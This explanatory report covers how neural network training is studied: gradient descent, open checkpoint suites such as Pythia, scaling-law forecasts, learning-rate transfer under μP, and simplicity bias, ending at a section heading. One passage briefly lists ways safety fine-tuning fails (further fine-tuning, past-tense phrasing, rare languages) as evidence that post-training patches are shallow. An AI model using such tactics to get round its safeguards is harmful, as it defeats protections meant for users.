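# How far research on deep learning can predict, redirect and design what training produces

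## How a neural network is trained and what the four research areas study

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the output is and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these shifts, the network can label photographs or write code, but its makers often cannot explain why it succeeds on one input and fails on another. Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour from step to step during training. Researchers on simplicity bias, memorisation, interpretability and fairness each study a part of that process.

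### Weights, loss and a single step

The language-model textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a network as many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and passes on one value. People measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights plus some added constants called biases. Current language models have from under a billion to trillions of parameters.

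The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network was. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the word that came next. *How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I like my coffee with cream and". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word is "sugar", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "sugar". The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of "sugar".

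To reduce the loss, the procedure computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Together these slopes form the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight against its slope:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each step.

A network with one weight shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, and the only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3. The loss is the squared error, and training starts at $w = 1$. The network predicts 2, the loss is $(2-6)^2 = 16$, and the slope is $2x(wx-6) = -16$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is $1 + 0.05 \times 16 = 1.8$. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and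 the loss to about 2.07. With a learning rate of 0.3, however, the first step would raise the weight to 5.8 and the loss from 16 to 31.36. In lecture slides, Tsvetkov (2022) gives the general rule that too high a rate overshoots and too low a rate takes too long.

Real training changes all the weights at once. Each step uses a batch, a group of examples whose losses the procedure averages before it computes the gradient. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for scientific study. Each training batch held 1,024 text sequences, about 2.1 million tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and a full run took 143,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00012 for the largest.

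Each training step overwrites the model's weights, so earlier versions are lost unless someone saves them. A saved copy is called a checkpoint. The Pythia team kept 154 checkpoints per model: one from before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

A training run starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained five small sizes of Pythia model nine more times each, with a new seed every time. Average test scores barely varied between seeds. Counting the original runs, only two of the fifty stood out, both with sudden spikes in the loss. Individual answers varied more, and on multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with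 the same recipe and nearly the same score can therefore get different questions right, and a finding from one run may not hold for another.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the language models in this research are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 6 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 36 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the word "it", a head can draw heavily on both "chicken" and "road", because "it" could refer to either. The head computes a query vector for the current token and a key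 vector for that token and each earlier one. It scores how well the query matches each key, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) comes after the attention heads and is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

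### Pretraining, post-training and "fix it in post"

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour, and Jurafsky and Martin list three. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

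The first stage takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training of an open model with 32 billion parameters at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens and two short stages on curated and long documents together took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings.

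Yet developers usually deal with unwanted behaviour in the later stages. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call this habit "fix it in post", after the film-makers' practice of leaving mistakes on set for the editors. Developers train on huge and lightly curated datasets, wait to see what goes wrong, and then correct it with further fine-tuning or with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that such repairs are shallow. Safety fine-tuning can fail when someone fine-tunes the model again on harmless data, phrases a forbidden question in the past tense, or asks it in a language that is rare online. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for the prompt "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's prompts without telling them. This made the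 pictures more varied but did not change the model's underlying association between CEOs and white men.

These cases show that patches fail, but not yet that a change during training would have done better. Critics of the programme also doubt that the field needs a theory of training.

### Why the run matters as well as the result

A researcher who has only a finished model can study how it produces an answer by checking which parts are active and what happens when one is switched off. Explaining why the model came to work that way requires studying the training run. Naomi Saphra, one of the position paper's authors, argued for doing so in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. In the title, she mocks explaining a network without considering how it developed, much as people once explained animals without evolution.

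Saphra's central comparison is to the human tailbone, the remnant of a tail. A structure in a network may also have been useful early in training and since lost its function. There is good reason to expect such leftovers in language models, because they change so much during training. Their early predictions resemble simple counts of short word sequences, and they learn other linguistic patterns later. Some structures may instead be side effects of training that never had a function. Anyone who assumes that a model relies on a readable structure in its final weights may therefore be telling a just-so story. In image classifiers, for example, researchers found that neurons that respond to a single class were dispensable.

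Disabling a structure and seeing whether performance drops does not settle whether the structure is responsible for an ability. As Saphra explained in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a neuron may interact with so much of the network that disabling it does some damage without revealing what the neuron was for. Observing when a structure appears during training provides evidence that the finished model lacks, since a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

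An example from Saphra's own work shows the difference. Saphra and co-authors trained text classifiers with many seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. The clusters may have been separate end points where runs could get stuck, or one may have held slower runs that would have reached the other in time. Both explanations fitted the final models, but the checkpoints supported the first. Models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly tied to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

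The argument shows that leftovers are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. Saphra also grants that watching a training run does not prove cause and effect, which requires intervening, and that some simple claims about a finished model need no history. Saphra proposes only that researchers repeat any analysis of a final model on several of its checkpoints, which takes little extra work. Even people who follow a run often look only at its loss curve, the plot of average loss against training step. Trott points out that an average over thousands of examples can fall smoothly while the model learns grammar at one time and word meanings at another.

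### Predict, intervene, design

Researchers who study the training run need a way to tell whether their understanding of it is improving. Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before.

Predicting means forecasting a property of the trained model before the training run ends, ideally before it begins. A baker can similarly tell from a bread recipe without yeast that the loaf will be flat. Developers can already predict loss using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a result to model size, data and compute.

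Intervening means changing a training run while it is under way so that it ends differently. A developer who notices an unwanted bias growing might change the mix of data for the remaining steps, much as a baker covers a crust with foil when it browns too fast.

Design means choosing a property in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces it, even when other people run it. The paper's test case is a hypothetical image generator that should show women in each profession exactly as often as US labour statistics record them. Matching the training pictures to those rates does not achieve this, and according to the paper, no known training method does.

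The ability to predict, redirect or design what training produces is evidence of understanding, but it can exist without understanding. A forecaster can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes the trend, and a developer can find a training recipe that works by trying many. How strictly to test a claim of prediction or control is therefore a separate question.

### What each area asks

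Researchers who study simplicity bias ask whether networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. They also try to work out which of several definitions of "simple" correctly predicts the order in which networks learn patterns.

Researchers who study memorisation ask which passages of the training data a model will later be able to reproduce word for word. Such passages can contain private details or copyrighted text, so researchers also look for training methods that limit how many the model can reproduce.

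Interpretability researchers look for circuits in networks, which are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Those who study training ask when a circuit forms, what makes it form, and whether a different random seed would have produced the same one.

Fairness researchers study how imbalances in data, such as a shortage of women in pictures of engineers, lead a model to treat people unequally. They want to know at which stage a model starts to exaggerate an imbalance and what change to the data or the objective would prevent it.

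Biderman and colleagues praise the work on memorisation and see a promising foundation in simplicity bias. They think interpretability has produced some of the best work on training but remains mostly descriptive, and that fairness research is further behind and "largely uninterested in catching up". These judgements are brief and come from interested parties, since Biderman also led the Pythia project and one of the memorisation studies that the paper discusses.

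### Pythia and the open model suites

This research requires checkpoints and the training data that produced them, and in 2023 almost no public language model came with both. The Pythia paper compared model families by the model with the fewest available checkpoints, which had 2 in Meta's OPT family, 8 in BLOOM and 30 in GPT-Neo. Every Pythia model had 154. EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed.

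Within each version of Pythia, models of all sizes train on the same data in the same order, which is the suite's most useful feature. If a small and a large model from the same version differ at step 20,000, differences in training data cannot be the cause. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs every batch, so a researcher can look up when a model was trained on a given sentence, or go back to a checkpoint and retrain the rest of the run on altered data.

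Researchers still use Pythia three years later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding matrix develops, uses it as the controlled family. It rules out other suites because TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes only at step 5,000 and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how models learn to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, uses Pythia partly because its additional seeds let researchers check whether a result holds when the seed changes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares Pythia with three newer families trained on other data to see whether skills appear in a similar order.

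Pythia is now dated, however. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* noted that the largest Pythia model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2's successor suite, Olmicro, has five model sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints. Four fifths of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention, so findings about attention heads in Pythia may not apply to Olmicro.

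Larger open runs include K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM released it in September 2026 with its data, code and checkpoints, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. Repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds are even rarer than open runs. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten seeds per model size, but only up to 410 million parameters, about 1/900 the size of the largest K2 Horizon model.

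## What counts as predicting or controlling training

Because a fitted curve can be right without explaining anything, Biderman and colleagues treat the abilities to predict, intervene and design as signs of a theory and not as the theory itself, which would have to explain why training produces the behaviour it does. They take their picture of a good theory from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed five marks of one in *The Essential Tension* (1977). Following later writers, they split one of Kuhn's five, consistency, into two:

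- empirical accuracy: the theory's predictions come true
- internal consistency: its claims do not contradict one another
- external consistency: it agrees with other scientific theories
- scope: it has consequences beyond the observations that prompted it
- simplicity: it rests on few independent assumptions
- fruitfulness: it brings to light new phenomena, or unnoticed links between known ones

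Biderman and colleagues think it makes little sense to apply these criteria to most current AI research, because that research isn't meant to produce theories. For example, a paper that reports a better benchmark score contains no wider claims to check for scope or consistency.

### Practical tests

Kuhn's criteria suit a whole theory. A single claim to have predicted or controlled training calls for narrower questions:

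1. Did the researchers state the forecast before the run? Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 came across an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue to match. The moth turned up more than four decades later. A researcher who already has the result can try many formulas and publish the one that fits.
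2. Does the forecast beat a cheap baseline? Models of similar size often have similar losses, so even the guess that the next model will match the last one can look accurate.
3. Does the result hold for new seeds, sizes and data? A pattern from one run may be an accident of that run.
4. Did the researchers compare their intervention with a control run, which is the same in every respect except the change? Otherwise the improvement may come from a different seed or from extra training.
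5. What did the change cost in other abilities? A model that has barely learned to write will not repeat private text, but nobody would count that as success.

### The loss formula

Loss is the property that researchers forecast best, so it is a good place to try the tests. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

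$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss due to limited data. Both terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, leaving $E$, the loss that more parameters and data cannot remove.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the five constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by fitting the formula again. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart.

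| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted constants give

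$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

At this loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). The original constants give a loss of 1.921 instead.

Nearly all of the forecast loss is the constant $E$. Model size and training data contribute only 0.157, so an error of 2% in the total loss would be about a quarter of the part that a developer can change by altering them.

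The formula is most useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a model four times as large as Chinchilla, trained on a quarter of the tokens, would need the same computation. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.992 for that model, which is worse than Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated that the computation used to train Gopher, an earlier model, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times the tokens. They then trained Chinchilla to that plan, and it outperformed Gopher. They made the forecast before the run, and Gopher served as a rough control, although predicting which model will do better is easier than predicting the exact loss.

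When Besiroglu and colleagues refit the constants, they found errors in how the 2022 paper had estimated them. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself had 20, and both the paper's two other methods and the refit gave about 20. The main cause was that the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. It also reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

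Even a careful fit leaves the constants uncertain. The standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$, because a higher $B$ with a higher $\beta$ gives almost the same curve over the sizes that anyone has measured. Fitting also involves arbitrary choices. The usual procedure tries 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the limits and spacing of this grid are rules of thumb. The practical advice on model size and data has proved more reliable than the constants. It still held when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original method and results in several ways.

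The formula does well on two of Kuhn's standards, accuracy and fruitfulness. It was fruitful because it showed that developers were making their models too large for their data. But it does not explain why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponents. On both questions, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, "We still do not know." Some researchers trace the exponents to the number of dimensions along which the data varies, and others to a power law in how often different skills are needed, but no one can yet reliably derive them from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues are still hopeful, because Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also found regularities that others explained only later.

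### How far ahead the loss forecast reaches

Marin, a project that builds models in the open, provides the clearest example of a forecast recorded before a training run. Its Delphi suite is a series of models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast for its largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model with $10^{23}$ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

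*Meta Models* (2026) tested several forecasts of loss on the seven largest Delphi runs, using 81 smaller runs as evidence. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). A plain fit of the Hoffmann formula missed by 0.149, about eight times as much, so the formula alone is not enough to match the team's accuracy.

A general-purpose statistical model, trained on the 81 runs to correct the formula's mistakes, had the smallest average error, 0.009. Biderman and colleagues warn about this kind of success, because the corrections don't explain why a given setting raises or lowers the loss. The model was also fitted after the results were known, and its error grew from about 0.006 nats at $10^{22}$ FLOPs to 0.032 at $10^{23}$.

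Other work confirms that forecasts get worse with distance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reexamined the original Chinchilla data. The formula fit the data well when all the runs were included, but when it was fit only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the others got worse as the gap in compute widened. Forecasters also tend to overstate their certainty. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, the standard 95% intervals covered the true losses at larger scales only 61% of the time.

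One reason is that errors in small runs affect the forecast for a larger one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates by how much. Suppose a researcher measures the loss at five evenly spaced sizes, fits a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes, and reads off the value three steps beyond the last. The largest of the five runs then has a weight of 1.2 in the forecast, the middle one 0.2 and the smallest −0.8. If the largest run's loss is 1% too high because of a poor learning rate, the forecast will be about 1.2% too high. Good forecasts therefore require settings such as the learning rate to be well chosen at every size.

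The formula can be wrong when data is scarce. As the amount of data approaches zero, the loss it predicts grows without limit, although an untrained model's loss is finite. It also predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss, but a very large network can fit a small dataset so closely that it does worse on new text.

Forecasting is easier once the run has started. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), developers can generally estimate the final loss about a third of the way through training. Researchers have also fitted loss formulas to models trained with privacy guarantees and to the gaps between dialects. All these forecasts are of loss, but developers mostly want to know what a model will be able to do.

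### Benchmark scores

A benchmark usually counts only right answers, which hides gradual progress. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability they give the correct option on a four-option question rises from 10% to 35%, while one wrong option stays at 40%. The loss on the correct answer falls throughout, but the score stays at zero until a slightly larger model gives the correct option the highest probability.

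Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores scale predictably on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of many sizes on several datasets. For each task they checked whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

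Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend depends on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene, models trained on the web datasets C4 and RedPajama follow the same line when loss is measured on C4. When it is measured on computer code, training on C4 appears much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looks better when loss is measured on C4 and C4 looks better when it is measured on code, so the choice of text could change which dataset a developer picks.

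Trends also did not always carry over from one study to another. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with its own models. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean line in the other, perhaps because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. One study showed a trend on the reading test BoolQ, but the other did not because its models' losses were too close together.

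The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit a straight line in one collection of models. A score that jumps may still follow an S-shaped curve that a better method could forecast, and Lourie and colleagues limit their verdict to current practice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more favourable results from Krajewski and colleagues, in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute, provided that the researchers controlled the training conditions. Such conditions hold more often within one developer's ladder of models than across a set of public ones.

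Newer methods use signals that change before the score does. To forecast scores for Delphi, the Marin team first predicts the probability that a model gives to correct answers, which improves smoothly even while the score is near chance. The team then converts this probability to a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other groups' models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped fit, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Like the statistical model for Delphi, it gives no explanation for its forecasts.

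The largest reported improvement is on hard tasks, where small models score almost nothing and so provide no trend. In van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the remedy is to help the small models. The researchers give a model part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some of the words masked. A third method lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. They then fit a single curve to the accuracy of all the small models at every level of help:

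$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\left(F,\; \ell + (a - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

$C$ is the logarithm of compute or model size, $H$ is the level of help, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constants $\ell$ and $a$ set the bottom and top of the S, and $F$ is a floor for models that are still guessing. The method works because, at equal accuracy, a fixed amount of help replaces a roughly fixed increase in scale. To forecast a large model's score without help, the researchers put in its $C$ and set $H$ to zero.

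The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A prediction fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute came within 3 points of this score, while the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. Researchers had rarely applied earlier methods to benchmarks like two of these three, the mathematics competition AIME and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) said that nobody had yet tried those methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

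These forecasts pass the baseline test by a wide margin, but van Adrichem and colleagues made them after the large models existed. The main results also leave out cases in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. That is reasonable for showing where hints help, but 4.3 points is not the error to expect on a randomly chosen benchmark. The GSM8K result used the version of the method with a stronger model, which was given the solution, and a frontier developer may not have a stronger model.

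### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The loss formula describes models with well-tuned hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose themselves, such as the learning rate. Developers can afford to find good values by trial and error for a small model, but not for a large one. Good values are also hard to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* found no formula that fully captured how the loss varies when the settings are off their best values.

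Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, removes the need for much of that forecast. It is a set of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width, the number of units in each layer, so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the procedure of tuning a small model this way and copying its settings to a large one. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the width of a small image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

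The cause shows up in a single training step. Take a network that multiplies its input $x$ by a list of $n$ weights $U$ and then combines the $n$ results with a second list $V$, so that the output is $V^{\top}Ux$. By the usual rules, the entries of $U$ start with a variance of 1 and those of $V$ with a variance of $1/n$, which gives an output of moderate size. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The output becomes

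$$\left[(1 + \theta^{2})\,V^{\top}U + \theta\,(U^{\top}U + V^{\top}V)\right]x$$

The change in the output scales with $U^{\top}U$, which is about $n$ because it is the sum of $n$ squares that each average 1. The step moves the output by roughly $256\,\theta x$ with 256 units and $8192\,\theta x$ with 8,192 units, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network makes training diverge in the wide one.

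μP starts $V$ smaller, with a variance of $1/n^2$, and uses a learning rate of $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. The terms with $U^{\top}U$ and $V^{\top}V$ turn into $\theta\,U^{\top}U/n$ and $\theta n V^{\top}V$. Each is about $\theta$, so the step changes the output by about $2\theta x$ whatever the width.

Lowering one learning rate for the whole network would not achieve this. In a wide transformer it would tame the output, but the word embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens at the input) would then hardly learn. The layers need different rules. For Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, they are as follows:

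| Part of the network | Initial variance, usual rule | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, usual rule | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Hidden weights | 1/width | 1/width | fixed | 1/width |
| Output weights | 1/width | 1/width² | fixed | 1/width |

If a developer tunes a model of width 256 and then builds one of width 4,096, μP cuts the learning rate for the hidden weights to a sixteenth and leaves the rate for the input weights unchanged. It also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors rather than by its square root, because queries and keys become correlated during training.

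Sums of random numbers illustrate why the best setting then carries over across widths. The sum of $n$ independent random numbers with an average of zero has a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the best factor by which to multiply it changes with $n$. If the factor is written as $c/\sqrt{n}$, one value of $c$ works for every large $n$, because the scaled sum approaches a fixed distribution. In μP, the effect of an update likewise approaches a fixed limit as the width grows, and so does the curve of loss against learning rate.

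*Tensor Programs V* tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and it lowered the test loss from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683. Copying settings from the small model under the usual rules made training diverge, which shows that the paper's rules mattered. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, the search used a model 168 times smaller and took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model of twice its size.

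Two differences between the runs weaken the GPT-3 comparison. The team retrained the model with its original settings as a control, but later discovered that this run handled word positions differently from the μP run. The μP run also needed more precise arithmetic to keep it from diverging. The μP model's validation loss was lower (1.98 against 2.03), but some of that gain may come from these differences. The gain was also uneven. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, the μP model did better without examples in the prompt (73.5% against 70.8%) and worse with several (74.7% against 77.1%).

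Even so, μP comes closer to design than anything in loss forecasting. Its makers chose a property in advance, used theory to derive rules that should produce it, and published those rules for others to apply. Simon and colleagues count it among the cases where theory has helped practice, though sceptics of such theory dispute this. But the property μP targets concerns the training process. A well-tuned learning rate lowers the loss but does not determine which passages a model memorises or how it treats different groups of people.

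The theory also has gaps, since it describes networks of unlimited width and real ones are finite. For the method to save money, the small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate has settled, yet its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Experiments show that such widths exist, but *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why. Hayou proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for linear networks, which lack the nonlinear operations between layers that let real networks learn complex functions. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that a few statistics of the network settle early and largely determine the best settings.

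In practice, settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, do not carry over, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that the benefit appears mainly early in training, and that longer runs require changes to weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero.

### From width to depth

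Large models have more layers as well as wider ones, and the original theory covered only width. A deeper model adds more contributions to the residual stream, and later versions of μP shrink each one:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_{\ell} + L^{-\alpha}\,F_{\ell}(h_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $F_{\ell}$ is what the layer computes, $L$ is now the number of layers, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly depth shrinks each contribution. The total stays bounded with $\alpha = 0.5$ if the contributions point in unrelated directions, and with $\alpha = 1$ even if they all point in the same direction. Earlier theorists preferred 0.5 and argued that settings could not truly carry over between depths under either value.

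*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both values of $\alpha$ on models with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and the best initial spread of the weights stayed the same as depth grew only when $\alpha = 1$. This version, called CompleteP, also requires adjustments to weight decay and some of the optimiser's other constants. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP reached the same loss as ordinary μP with 11.8% less compute when each model had its best shape, and with 34.4% less in a 179-layer model. The loss depended less on the learning rate in a realistic training set-up than in short test runs, so the advantage was smaller. Simon and colleagues still consider it unsettled which of the two depth limits matters more.

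Work in 2026 has extended to other kinds of network. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) derives a rule for how the learning rate should change with depth in both image networks and transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends μP to models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. It notes that earlier experiments had tested pure transformers with up to 10 billion parameters.

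Marin's largest Delphi model is bigger than that, and its recipe uses a rule of the CompleteP type. The rule also corrects for the length of training by multiplying the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. Keeping the runs well tuned at every size probably also helped Marin forecast the loss, since a badly tuned run among the larger models would have distorted the loss curve.

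## Simplicity bias and the order in which patterns are learned

A loss forecast predicts a model's final loss, but not which patterns the model learns during training or in what order. Research on simplicity bias studies these questions. If a network learns simple patterns first and complex ones later, it ends up with both, but if it learns only the simple ones, it may fail on new data where they no longer hold.

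### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers use the word in at least four senses:

- Low frequency: a function is simple if its output changes slowly as the input changes. In a record of outdoor temperatures, the rise and fall over the year is a low-frequency pattern, and the jitter from hour to hour is a high-frequency one. Researchers call the preference for slowly varying functions spectral bias.
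- Low-order statistics: the simplest facts about a dataset are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel in photographs of ships. Next come covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together, and then statistics that involve three or more pixels at once. The preference for the lower orders is the distributional simplicity bias.
- Few directions: people's height, weight and shoe size vary mostly along one direction, overall size. A model is simple in this sense if it uses only a few such directions in the data.
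- Short description: a pattern is simple if a short computer program can express it.

These senses often agree, but they can differ even in a single artificial neuron. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one neuron to separate two classes of points in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. One neuron can only draw a straight boundary, so the boundary didn't become more complex during training, but its direction changed in stages. At first the direction depended only on the average position of each class, then also on the covariances, and finally also on higher-order statistics, which moved the boundary towards the best possible line.

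In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Kalimeris and colleagues found that training begins with an essentially linear classifier and adds complexity later, but they left open which measure of complexity increases. Researchers still had not agreed on an answer in 2026. Biderman and colleagues point out that spectral bias is about the function a network computes and distributional bias is about the data, so neither is a more general form of the other. They suggest that the two could be united if networks just learn the patterns that occur most often, and the data people collect happen to be rich in smooth patterns with simple statistics.

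### A network whose learning order can be calculated

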